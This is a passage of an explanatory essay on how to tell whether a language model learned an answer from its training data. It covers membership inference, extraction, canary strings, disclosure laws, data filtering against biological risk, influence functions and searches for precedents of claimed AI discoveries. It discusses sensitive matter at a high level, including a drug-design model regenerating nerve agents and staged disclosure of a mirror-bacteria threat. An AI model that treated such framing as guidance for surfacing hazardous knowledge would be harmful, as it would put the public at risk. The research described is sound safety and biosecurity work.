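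score(x) = L(x) for the target model − L(x) for the reference model

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that if the target model and a reference model both predict a passage well, the passage is simply easy, but if only the target does, it may have memorised the passage. The score is the target's loss minus the reference's. If the losses on a legal notice are 0.4 for the target and 0.5 for the reference, the score is −0.1, which means very little. If the losses on an obscure letter are 1.2 and 3.1, the score is −1.9, which suggests that the letter was in the target's training data.

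One reference model may be a poor guide, because it might happen to be unusually bad at predicting that letter. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many reference models, some trained on the passage and some not. This gives two sets of losses, and the test asks which set the target's loss fits better:

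ratio(x) = probability of the target's loss if x was in the data ÷ probability of that loss if x was not

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues also argued for judging such tests by how many training texts they identify when false alarms are very rare, such as one in a thousand. A test with respectable average accuracy may be unable to identify any single text with confidence.

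### Tests that were really detecting dates

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need some texts that they know were in the training data and some that they know were not. One popular benchmark chose them by date, treating Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members and those written after the start of 2023 as non-members. Several tests did well on it, but *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler program that did better. The program counted the words in each article, without using the language model, and identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

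The counting program could succeed because articles from 2023 mention events and use words that older ones don't. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes this as, in effect, answering the question "is this data from before or after 2023?" Any membership test that scored well on those articles might have done the same. Samples from the same period can still differ. Developers often remove repeated documents from the training data but not from the text they set aside for comparison, and a word-counting program can sometimes detect this difference too.

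Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to choose the samples. Some developers publish the order in which they used the training data, along with copies of the model saved during training. Because the developers had shuffled the data first, the passages used by a certain point should not differ on average from those not yet used. On samples chosen this way, the word-counting programs did no better than chance, as expected if the two groups are alike. The researchers then tried six published membership tests on open models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none did significantly better than chance as measured by AUC. This is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a random member than to a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. One test showed some promise on the smallest model, where it identified 2.5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, but it did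 worse on the larger ones.

The tests might fail for several reasons. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that each text leaves only a faint trace when the corpus is huge and the model is trained on it only once. It also points out that texts in the training data often share long strings of words with texts outside it, which makes it unclear what counts as being in the data. For instance, an article that a developer left out may still be quoted on dozens of other pages in the corpus.

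### What strong tests can achieve

The tests in Wang and colleagues' study used little compute, so a test that used more might still work. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on samples from a large collection of web text.

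LiRA beat chance this time, but not by much. When the researchers trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the size of the model. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million weights and lowest for one with 489 million, but it had no simple relation to size. For one model trained with ten passes through its data, the AUC rose to 0.797. LiRA also tended to detect texts used late in training more easily than those used early.

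Hayes and colleagues then checked the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to have been in the training data. The test was right about 713 of them and wrong about the other 287, while guessing would have been right about 500 times. Testing a commercial model this way would also require training many similar models, and few outsiders could afford to train even one.

Even with a fairly good test, a flag is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a test detects 5% of the documents that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not, which is better than anything Wang and colleagues measured. An investigator applies it to 2,000 documents, half of which were in the training data. It flags 50 documents that were in the data and 10 that were not, so a flagged document has about an 83% chance of having been in the data, up from 50% before the test. It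 leaves 950 documents that were in the data and 990 that were not unflagged, so an unflagged document still has about a 49% chance.

The reliability of a hit also depends on what share of the tested documents were in the training data. If only 100 of 10,000 documents had been in it, the same test would flag 5 members and 99 non-members, so a flagged document would have less than a 5% chance of being a member. At that rate, someone who ran the test on every paper in a field and reported the hits as members would be wrong about most of them.

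These calculations assume that the investigator knows the test's false alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model again without the text and seeing how often the test still gave a hit, and an outsider lacks the corpus, the training method and the money. Testing the model on texts written after its training does not help, because the difference in date can itself affect the result.

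An author also cannot settle the question by comparing how well a model predicts her published text and an alternative version she kept private. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that he could as easily have been Leo Osborne as Harry Potter. A model trained on a corpus with all of her books removed would still predict "Harry Potter" far better than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles have spread the name. Some authors made a related mistake when they sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. It could have learned to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages. Similarly, a chatbot that can describe a dangerous experiment may have learned about it from news reports rather than the paper.

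### Extraction and the length of a match

Extraction gives much stronger evidence. If a model outputs a long passage that matches a particular text word for word, coincidence is very unlikely. Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 90%, which is high for ordinary prose. The chance that it produces 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Most passages that a model has not memorised are far less predictable.

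Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to count text as memorised, according to Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper was criticising *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which claimed that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books. That paper counted any run of five matching words and pooled the matches from up to a hundred outputs per book excerpt. A run like Cooper's invented example, "two cups on the table", could appear by chance in a hundred books' worth of text. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of each excerpt, which might have given away some of the wording.

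Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But the paper did not test the method on books the models had never seen, so it is unclear how much of the 85 to 90% was coincidence. Cooper has developed rival measures of memorisation and so is not neutral, but the infini-gram counts also suggest that short matches are weak evidence, although such matches are much easier to find in a corpus of 360 billion tokens than in a single book. Cooper published the criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked about using the paper as evidence.

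Testing a method on unseen text can show how long a match has to be to indicate memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages that were not in it. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for 1.8% of the others, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent successes on the training passages were therefore good guesses.

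The researchers turned this comparison into a general test. They measure how likely the model is to produce the suspect passage, then do the same for a number of similar passages, called controls, that were not in the training data. If there are N controls, and k of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, the chance of such a high score without memorisation is at most

(k + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

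If none of 99 controls scores as high as the suspect passage, the probability that an unseen passage would do this by chance is 1%. The test also guards against prompts that give the answer away. If someone tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence, it will repeat the controls just as readily, so the suspect passage will not stand out. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a published method that gets a model to produce a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method worked on Llama 2, an older model, but it also worked on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method cannot show it. The test is reliable only if the controls resemble the suspect passage and are absent from the training data. If the data is secret, nobody outside the company can be certain of either.

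When a model reproduces a book almost in full, little statistical analysis is needed to tell that the book was in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books from a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial models. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly complete copies of any books, and most attempts across the four models yielded 10% of the text or less.

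Even a perfect extraction shows only that the passage was in the training data, not which copy of it. A famous page of Harry Potter could have come from the book or from one of the many websites that quote it. Extraction also works best on texts that appear many times in the corpus, and these are mostly famous texts whose availability nobody disputes. A hazardous method described in a single obscure thesis would be much harder to extract, although its origin would matter far more to the argument about whether dangerous knowledge is already public.

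The two kinds of test can also disagree. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that LiRA had correctly identified as members, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to obtain with 90% confidence. Cooper and colleagues found strong evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages that it was far too unlikely to produce in any realistic number of attempts.

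### Canary strings

Before publishing a text, an author can add a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters that makes the text easier to detect in training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, contains one. Developers can search for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model later reproduces the string, it must have learned from something that contained it.

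It is also possible to detect a canary that the model doesn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then later measure the model's loss on that number and on all the others it might have picked. If the model had never been trained on the article, the real number would be no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so the chance that it would rank among the k lowest losses out of N is at most k ÷ N. If the real number ranked in the top thousand out of a billion, the chance of a false alarm would be at most one in a million. Unlike ordinary membership inference, this calculation doesn't require retraining the model, because the publisher knows how it picked the number.

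The calculation is valid only if the number was random and did not spread to other pages. A canary in a popular benchmark can fail this condition, because people may quote it when they write about the benchmark. A model can also be trained on the benchmark without the canary, if someone copies the document and leaves out the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries do not stop a developer who wants to train on the test questions to raise its model's scores.

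Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks, which spread a signal through the whole text. A program generates or rewrites the text so that it uses certain words slightly more often, and a secret random key determines which words. A model trained on enough of this text will also use those words more often, and a statistical test can detect this even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

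These methods could protect a sensitive dataset published next year, but they cannot help with most of the literature that worries biosecurity experts, because journal articles from the 1980s do not contain canaries.

### Why absence is so hard to show

These methods are better at showing that a text was in the training data than that it was not. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may have learned from a text without being able to reproduce it, so a failed extraction is not evidence that the text was absent. A negative membership test is almost no evidence of absence either, as the 2,000 documents showed, and a missing canary may mean only that the model did not memorise it.

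A model cannot have learned from a document that did not exist when its training ended, but the cut-off date that its developer gives may not be exact. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be more recent than the official cut-off. A chatbot with a search tool can also read documents that appeared after its training, so a recent fact in an answer doesn't show that the cut-off is wrong.

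A developer is in a much better position than an outsider because it can search its own corpus. At seven bytes per token, an infini-gram index of 15 trillion tokens would need about 105 terabytes of storage, a small expense for a company that can afford to train a model on that much text. If the search found the text of a disputed answer on a public web page, the company could name the page so that anyone could check it, which would be stronger evidence than a general statement that the information was public. If the search found nothing, the company would still have to look for paraphrases and translations before saying that the content was absent. The surest way to find out whether a model needed a text is to remove the text and its near-copies from the corpus and train a new model on the rest.

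A company that says its model learned an answer from public text can sometimes prove it. A critic who says the model produced something that was not in its training data has to prove an absence, which is rarely possible, and never possible when the corpus is secret. Her failure to prove it is therefore not evidence that the company is right.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act is one of two laws that now require developers to disclose information about their training data. It makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider has to name the large public datasets it used and list the web domains from which it collected the most material. Most companies must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while small companies can list fewer.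 The provider must also say whether it used licensed data, data from users or synthetic data.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, roughly how many items the datasets contain, and when the developer collected them. It must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. OpenAI published its training data summary in response to this law.

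Neither law requires a developer to list individual documents. If a journal's website is on the European list, the developer collected a lot of material from it, but a particular article may have been behind a paywall or removed by a filter. If the website is not on the list, it may have fallen below the top 10%, or the article may have reached the corpus through a copy on another site. A Californian summary that mentions "publicly available data" would read the same whether or not the article was included. There are reasons not to require a complete list. It would run to billions of entries and reveal a company's methods to competitors, and a list of just the hazardous documents would help people who wanted to misuse them find them.

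The summaries are more useful when they name a public dataset, because anyone can then search it for the document. If the document is there, the developer had it, but may have filtered it out before training. The summaries describe filtering only in general terms.

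## Can a model know what no training document states?

A complete, searchable list of a model's training documents would not be enough to determine what the model knows. Some of its knowledge may be diffuse, meaning that the model draws it from many documents, none of which states it in full. Swanson reached the idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome by combining findings from papers that did not state it. If training combines facts in this way, a search of the training documents for a dangerous answer may find nothing even though the model can give it. Deleting every document that contains the answer may also fail to remove it from the model.

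A model can also combine facts while it answers, for example to count the days between a gig and a wedding. If it writes out its reasoning, a reader may be able to follow the steps. Knowledge that forms during training is harder to notice, because the model gives the answer without showing any steps.

### A city known only by its distances

To test whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states, researchers must be sure that no document states it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, created such facts by giving five cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small dataset with about 5,000 statements per city, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

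The model could identify the city only by combining several statements. A distance from Sydney places the city on a circle, a distance from a second place narrows it to two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The model had to know the positions of Sydney and the other places from its earlier training. The researchers measured only from places at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a nearby place would have made the task too easy, and they altered the distances slightly so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

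The researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there, without showing it the statements again or letting it write out its reasoning. It consistently gave the right answers more often for City 50337 than it gave those same answers for the other hidden cities. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when the researchers put up to 200 statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had identified the cities during training, not when they were asked.

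Models also passed four other tests of this kind. In one, they learned how biased a coin was from the results of single flips, and in another they stated the rule behind a set of paired numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with later work in which models described a behaviour they had learned from examples that did not describe it.

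This is a small version of what Swanson did, except that he could list the papers he had combined. The task was easier than his, because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to link a new name to it, whereas Swanson proposed a treatment that nobody had described. The model was also trained on thousands of hints about each city, all in much the same form, while hints about a dangerous fact might be a few remarks scattered through trillions of tokens. Even so, the results were unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the number rules at all. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether models can infer more complicated facts this way.

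### Known weapons that were not in the training data

An earlier case involved a model that designs molecules rather than writing text. In 2021, a speaker from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, described an experiment at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, his team had used public data to generate thousands of structures similar to a known nerve agent, including the agent itself. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, published the result in 2022 with Fabio Urbina and two other co-authors. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* presents it as a thought experiment that "evolved into a computational proof". Ekins and his co-authors had not expected the model to propose known agents, because its training data did not include them.

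Chemists already knew about these agents, so that part of the output was public, but the model had not copied it. The known agents also gave the team an unplanned check, because other evidence had already shown them to be toxic.

The new structures had no such check. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, points out that nobody made or tested any of them, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The known agents in the model's output are encouraging evidence for the method, but weaker evidence than they seem, because the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules. A search that wide among molecules chemically similar to known poisons might be expected to include some known agents.

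### A test on a danger that was not yet public

Kevin Esvelt, whose chats appeared in the Times, had a rare chance to test language models on a threat that experts took seriously but had not yet made public. In 2024, he was one of the authors of a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules found in living things. The report warned that such cells might be catastrophic for people, animals and plants. It came out on 12 December 2024. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes tests that he ran before that date, when neither the models nor the volunteers could have learned from the report. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

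The conclusion was far from obvious. Esvelt says that all 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article were sceptical at first. But some relevant ideas were already public. The most useful source he found on the web was a 2010 Wired article about mirror-image versions of a different microbe. It scored 36 out of 100 when he graded it by the same rubric as the volunteers' answers.

Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released a mirror-image version of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Esvelt randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and the other two to use web search alone. The Claude group's predictions scored an average of 28.5, and the web group's 43.5. Claude often told people that the bacteria would lack the food to grow, and most of them seem to have accepted this.

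Esvelt himself then questioned Sonnet for 15 minutes. He tried not to reveal anything that would earn points on the rubric, but he kept asking the model for examples and telling it to reconsider, whether or not its answers were right. Its summary of the conversation scored 80. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 5 after the same kind of questioning and kept answering that mirror bacteria could not survive anywhere.

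From these results he proposed four stages that models might pass through:

1. The model cannot reason correctly about the threat, even when the person asking already knows about it. He placed Haiku here.
2. It can explain the threat to an expert who already knows about it, but not to other experts. He placed Sonnet here.
3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who does not know about it.
4. It can reveal the threat to someone with no relevant training.

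He had no examples of the last two stages. He mentions an even smaller trial by a developer in which another leading model also fell short of the third stage. He cautions that the boundaries between stages are blurred, that the same model might be at different stages for different threats, and that a new model could skip a stage.

The comparison between the two groups provides almost no evidence about whether Claude helped or hindered. If one person in the web group had scored 30 points lower, the groups would have had the same average. There are 66 ways to choose two people out of twelve, so a test based on rankings could have reached the usual 5% threshold only if the two people in the web group had taken the top two places or the bottom two. Sonnet also did the grading and might have favoured a summary it had written.

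The scores of 80 and 5 differ much more, but each comes from a single conversation with Esvelt, who knew the answer. He had no safeguard like the written-only rule in the Nth Country Experiment, and he acknowledges that his knowledge almost certainly helped him steer Sonnet away from tangents. The result still suggests that Sonnet could combine what it had learned into something close to the report's conclusions before they were public, but it is unclear how much of the combining Esvelt did.

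Sonnet dates from October 2024, so its failure to help other biologists is weak evidence about current models. Researchers can't reliably repeat the test on later models, because their training data may include the report or news coverage of it. A new test would need a threat that is still secret. Esvelt suggests that developers invite biologists with private concerns to question new models in secure conditions. He also suggests one model could do the questioning while another, trained to recognise a particular secret threat, checks the transcripts. The second model would itself be an information hazard, because it would contain the secret.

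### Tracing an answer to many documents

None of these studies shows which documents a model relied on. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be too expensive, but influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document.

The method asks what would happen if training gave one document, z, slightly more emphasis. The weights, θ, would settle at slightly different values, and the model would give a particular answer a slightly different probability. If f(θ) is the logarithm of that probability, then

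influence of z on the answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z, and ∇L(z, θ) lists how much that loss would change with each weight. H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z, θ) by −H⁻¹, the negative of H's inverse, gives the shift in the weights that extra emphasis on z would cause. The shift is small in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then converts the shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

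A model with one weight is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the weight is a guess at how long a concert will last, and that the training data consists of three concerts that lasted 1, 2 and 6 hours. If the loss on a concert of y hours is ½(θ − y)², training settles on the average, which is 3 hours, and H is 1. To find the influence on the guess itself, let f(θ) = θ, so that ∇f is also 1. The influence of the longest concert is then

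−1 × 1 × (3 − 6) = 3

That concert is one of three, so leaving it out reduces its emphasis by a third, and the formula predicts that the guess will fall by 1 hour, to 2. It would actually fall to 1.5, the average of the other two concerts. The estimate works best for small changes, such as leaving out one document among billions. But other assumptions behind the formula don't hold for real language models, for example that training has reached the lowest possible loss.

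For a model with billions of weights, H has far too many entries to calculate. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues described an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion weights. Much of the influence on a typical answer came from a small fraction of the training passages, though that fraction still contained a great many. In larger models, the influential passages more often shared a theme with the answer and not just its words. In large models, passages in one language also influenced answers in another. Surprisingly, a passage had almost no influence if it gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order from the answer.

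In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but hardly ever the answer to a mathematics problem. For mathematics problems, they tended to show how to do that type of calculation, and the documents that helped with one problem about the slope of a line tended to help with others.

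This is the clearest picture so far of diffuse knowledge in practice. The model appears to have learned to calculate the slope of a particular line from examples of people calculating other slopes. However, the researchers ranked only a sample of five million documents from the corpus, so some of the answers could have been in documents they didn't rank. Influence scores also only estimate what would happen if documents were missing from the training data, and checking those estimates requires training a model without the documents.

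### Training without the dangerous documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents about certain biological topics from some of the training sets. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but harmless by itself.

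Their filter had two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a blocklist of 6,178. A language model had picked these terms out of about 15,000 papers on the proxy topics. The second stage was a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained to tell relevant documents from ordinary biology. It checked each flagged document and could clear it.

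In the strong version of the filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main stage of training, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. In the weak version, they filtered the main stage the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where they removed 4.96%.

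The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the first, they gave the model a question and four possible answers. In the second, called a cloze test, they did not show it the options together, and they compared the probability the model assigned to each one.

| Model | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
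| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

Both filters lowered scores on the cloze test to about the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general knowledge. The filtered models were also slow to learn the missing material when the researchers tried to teach it to them. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they resisted learning it better than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. This suggests that the filters kept the models from acquiring the knowledge rather than merely hiding it.

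With the options shown, the filtered models still scored about ten points above chance. Test-taking skill may explain some of that margin. Three other language models had answered 405 of the 1,273 original questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues excluded those questions from the scores in the table, but the remaining ones may contain subtler clues. In another experiment, they gave filtered models documents that were deliberately wrong about the proxy topics, and this often raised the scores. False statements should not teach correct biology, so the researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

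The researchers then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well on these questions. The filter had removed facts but left the models able to read and use a passage about the same subject. A chatbot built on such a model could therefore get the missing facts from a search tool, although its user could read the same pages.

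In an evaluation, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but that figure is less reassuring than it seems because the researchers took the evaluation's web pages from those the blocklist had already flagged. The other documents were mainly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The evaluation therefore could not count a forum post or lecture transcript that discussed a proxy topic but used fewer than two of the listed terms.

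### What a genome model learned without the viruses

Evo 2, an open-weight model, learned from genetic sequences instead of text. To limit misuse, its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. At first this seemed to work, because Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations would affect those viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined the model's internal representations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. They could partly read some of the excluded knowledge from these representations, even without further training. Predictions based on the representations had a correlation of about 0.16 with the measured effects of mutations (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), comparable to that of a protein model whose developers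 had not excluded the viruses. For the virulence of influenza strains in mice, the correlation reached 0.46.

Neither model did well on the first test, so the comparison with the unfiltered model makes that result sound stronger than it is. The researchers also applied the same procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53% higher for mutations and 77% higher for virulence, which puts Llama's at about 0.10 and 0.26. Part of what they read from Evo 2 may therefore have been simpler features of the sequences that even Llama represents, rather than knowledge of viruses. The virulence test covered only influenza and had 332 cases. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are modest and do not show that the model is a real-world threat.

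Evo 2 could have got the rest in more than one way. Viruses depend on the cells they infect and use nearly the same genetic code, so learning which changes damage a bacterial protein may give a model diffuse knowledge of viral proteins too. Evo 2 may also have learned directly from viral sequences inside other genomes, which remain even if every virus is removed from the database. These sequences are remnants of old infections, and about 8% of the human genome comes from ancient retroviruses.

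### Filtering word by word

Something similar happened with text in 2019, when researchers found that GPT-2 had learned some basic French from training on English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that some of these documents contained short bits of French, such as a quoted phrase. A filter that judges whole documents can only keep or remove such a page in full.

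The researchers built a filter that classifies each token in the training data individually. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the filter by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked medical tokens based on the words before and after them, because a word like "virus" can also refer to computers. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the text the model was trained on, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

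The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With a filter for whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Scores in subjects far from medicine did not noticeably change, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which shares much of its content with medicine.

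The gap between token and document filtering shows that short fragments in otherwise unrelated documents can teach a model a lot. A blocklist that removes a document only when it contains two technical terms will leave many such fragments in the training data. Rathi and Radford also point out a limit of their own method. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any. For example, a lesson that uses a company's customers to explain survival graphs would help a model read medical papers, but no filter that looks for medical content would catch it.

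### Missed documents or inferred knowledge

If a model can still do something after its training data has been filtered, the filter may have missed documents that state the answer, perhaps in other words or another language, or the model may have inferred the answer from the remaining documents. On multiple-choice tests, the model may also have found a way to guess. The test score alone does not show which of these happened.

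The GPT-2 result should make people cautious about assuming that a model inferred what it knows, because the French was in the training data. The semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's corpus are another reason for caution, since most of them got past the usual filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to labelling errors, although removing more text, including some harmless text, can compensate. For text models, missed documents are a more likely explanation than inference until someone has looked for them.

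Further experiments could separate the two explanations. If the filter missed documents that state the answer, finding and removing more of them should steadily weaken the ability. If the model is inferring the answer from general knowledge, a more thorough search for such documents should make little difference, and the ability should fall only when the filter starts to remove that general knowledge too. Researchers could also add documents to the corpus before training that imply an invented fact but never state it. Treutlein and colleagues did not have to worry about missed documents because they used an invented name, City 50337, but they added their statements to a finished model. Running the same experiment during a model's main training would better show how diffuse knowledge forms there.

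Model size also matters, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective as the models grew, while GPT-4 inferred hidden facts better than GPT-3.5 did. The largest model Rathi and Radford filtered had 1.8 billion weights, so neither trend is strong evidence about the largest current models. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that answered short questions directly, but current models can reason at length first. Reasoning helped models recall stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests. It might also help a model rebuild a deleted fact from the textbook biology that a filter leaves in place, but none of these removal experiments tested that.

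The two explanations have opposite implications for the claim that an answer was already public. If the filter missed a document, some text states the answer, and the company may be able to show that it is public. If the model inferred the answer, the company could point only to the facts that imply it. It would also be much harder to remove the answer from the model. Treutlein and colleagues give standard laboratory protocols as an example of text that might hint at a dangerous fact, and a model trained without any such protocols would be of little use to biologists.

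## How can one tell whether a model's output is new?

Someone who says a model's dangerous answer was already public needs a precedent, an earlier publication that makes the same claim, whether the model copied the answer or inferred it. One precedent is enough to show that an answer was not new, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The best evidence on how often searches miss precedents comes from harmless fields such as mathematics, where people have announced new results from AI models and then learned that someone else had found them first.

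A thorough search has five steps:

1. Break the output into separate claims, because an answer can combine a textbook fact with a new one.
2. Search for each claim by its wording and by its meaning, including older terms and other languages.
3. Ask specialists, who may know of results that never reached an index or a journal.
4. Compare the date of any precedent with the model's training cut-off.
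5. Check what the model received from its user, from a search tool or from the people running it.

An earlier source for a claim shows that the claim is old, but not that the model copied it, since models can rediscover things as people can. Dates and records of what the model received help determine which happened.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has listed them on a website since 2023 and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). He later deleted the post. According to The Decoder, he had also claimed progress on 11 more problems.

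Bloom objected at once. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about that solved the problems. "Open" on his site means only that he has not seen a solution.

Olson's claim that GPT-5 took answers from the internet and presented them as its own seems unfair. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that when he asked ChatGPT about one problem, its response pointed to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to look for lost solutions to other problems and found nine more. The announcement mistakenly presented this successful literature search as a set of discoveries.

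Researchers at Google DeepMind had trouble with earlier solutions even though they were looking out for them. In December 2025, they gave the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 of its answers passed an automatic check, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of those solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Of the remaining 13, nine already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had identified the published solution for five of these and, for the other four, had produced a solution that people later found in print.

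That left four results that seemed new. The count fell from nine as the team, outside experts and finally the paper's readers found more precedents. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. The researchers spent more time checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems than on any other step.

Some of the precedents were in places where few people would look, and a search for papers that discuss the problem would miss them. Two mathematicians had answered one problem in passing in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising it. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese contest. A third, which Aletheia was not involved in solving, had a counterexample in print decades before Erdős posed it.

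Feng and colleagues also list four problems where people announced an AI solution as new and someone later found an earlier one. In one case, the AI's argument differed from the published one, so its method may have been new even though the answer was not. This is one reason to break an output into separate claims before searching. Another is that a claim may be unclear. Bloom has had to work out the most sensible version of some problems that Erdős stated ambiguously, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and searching for the wrong version is of little use.

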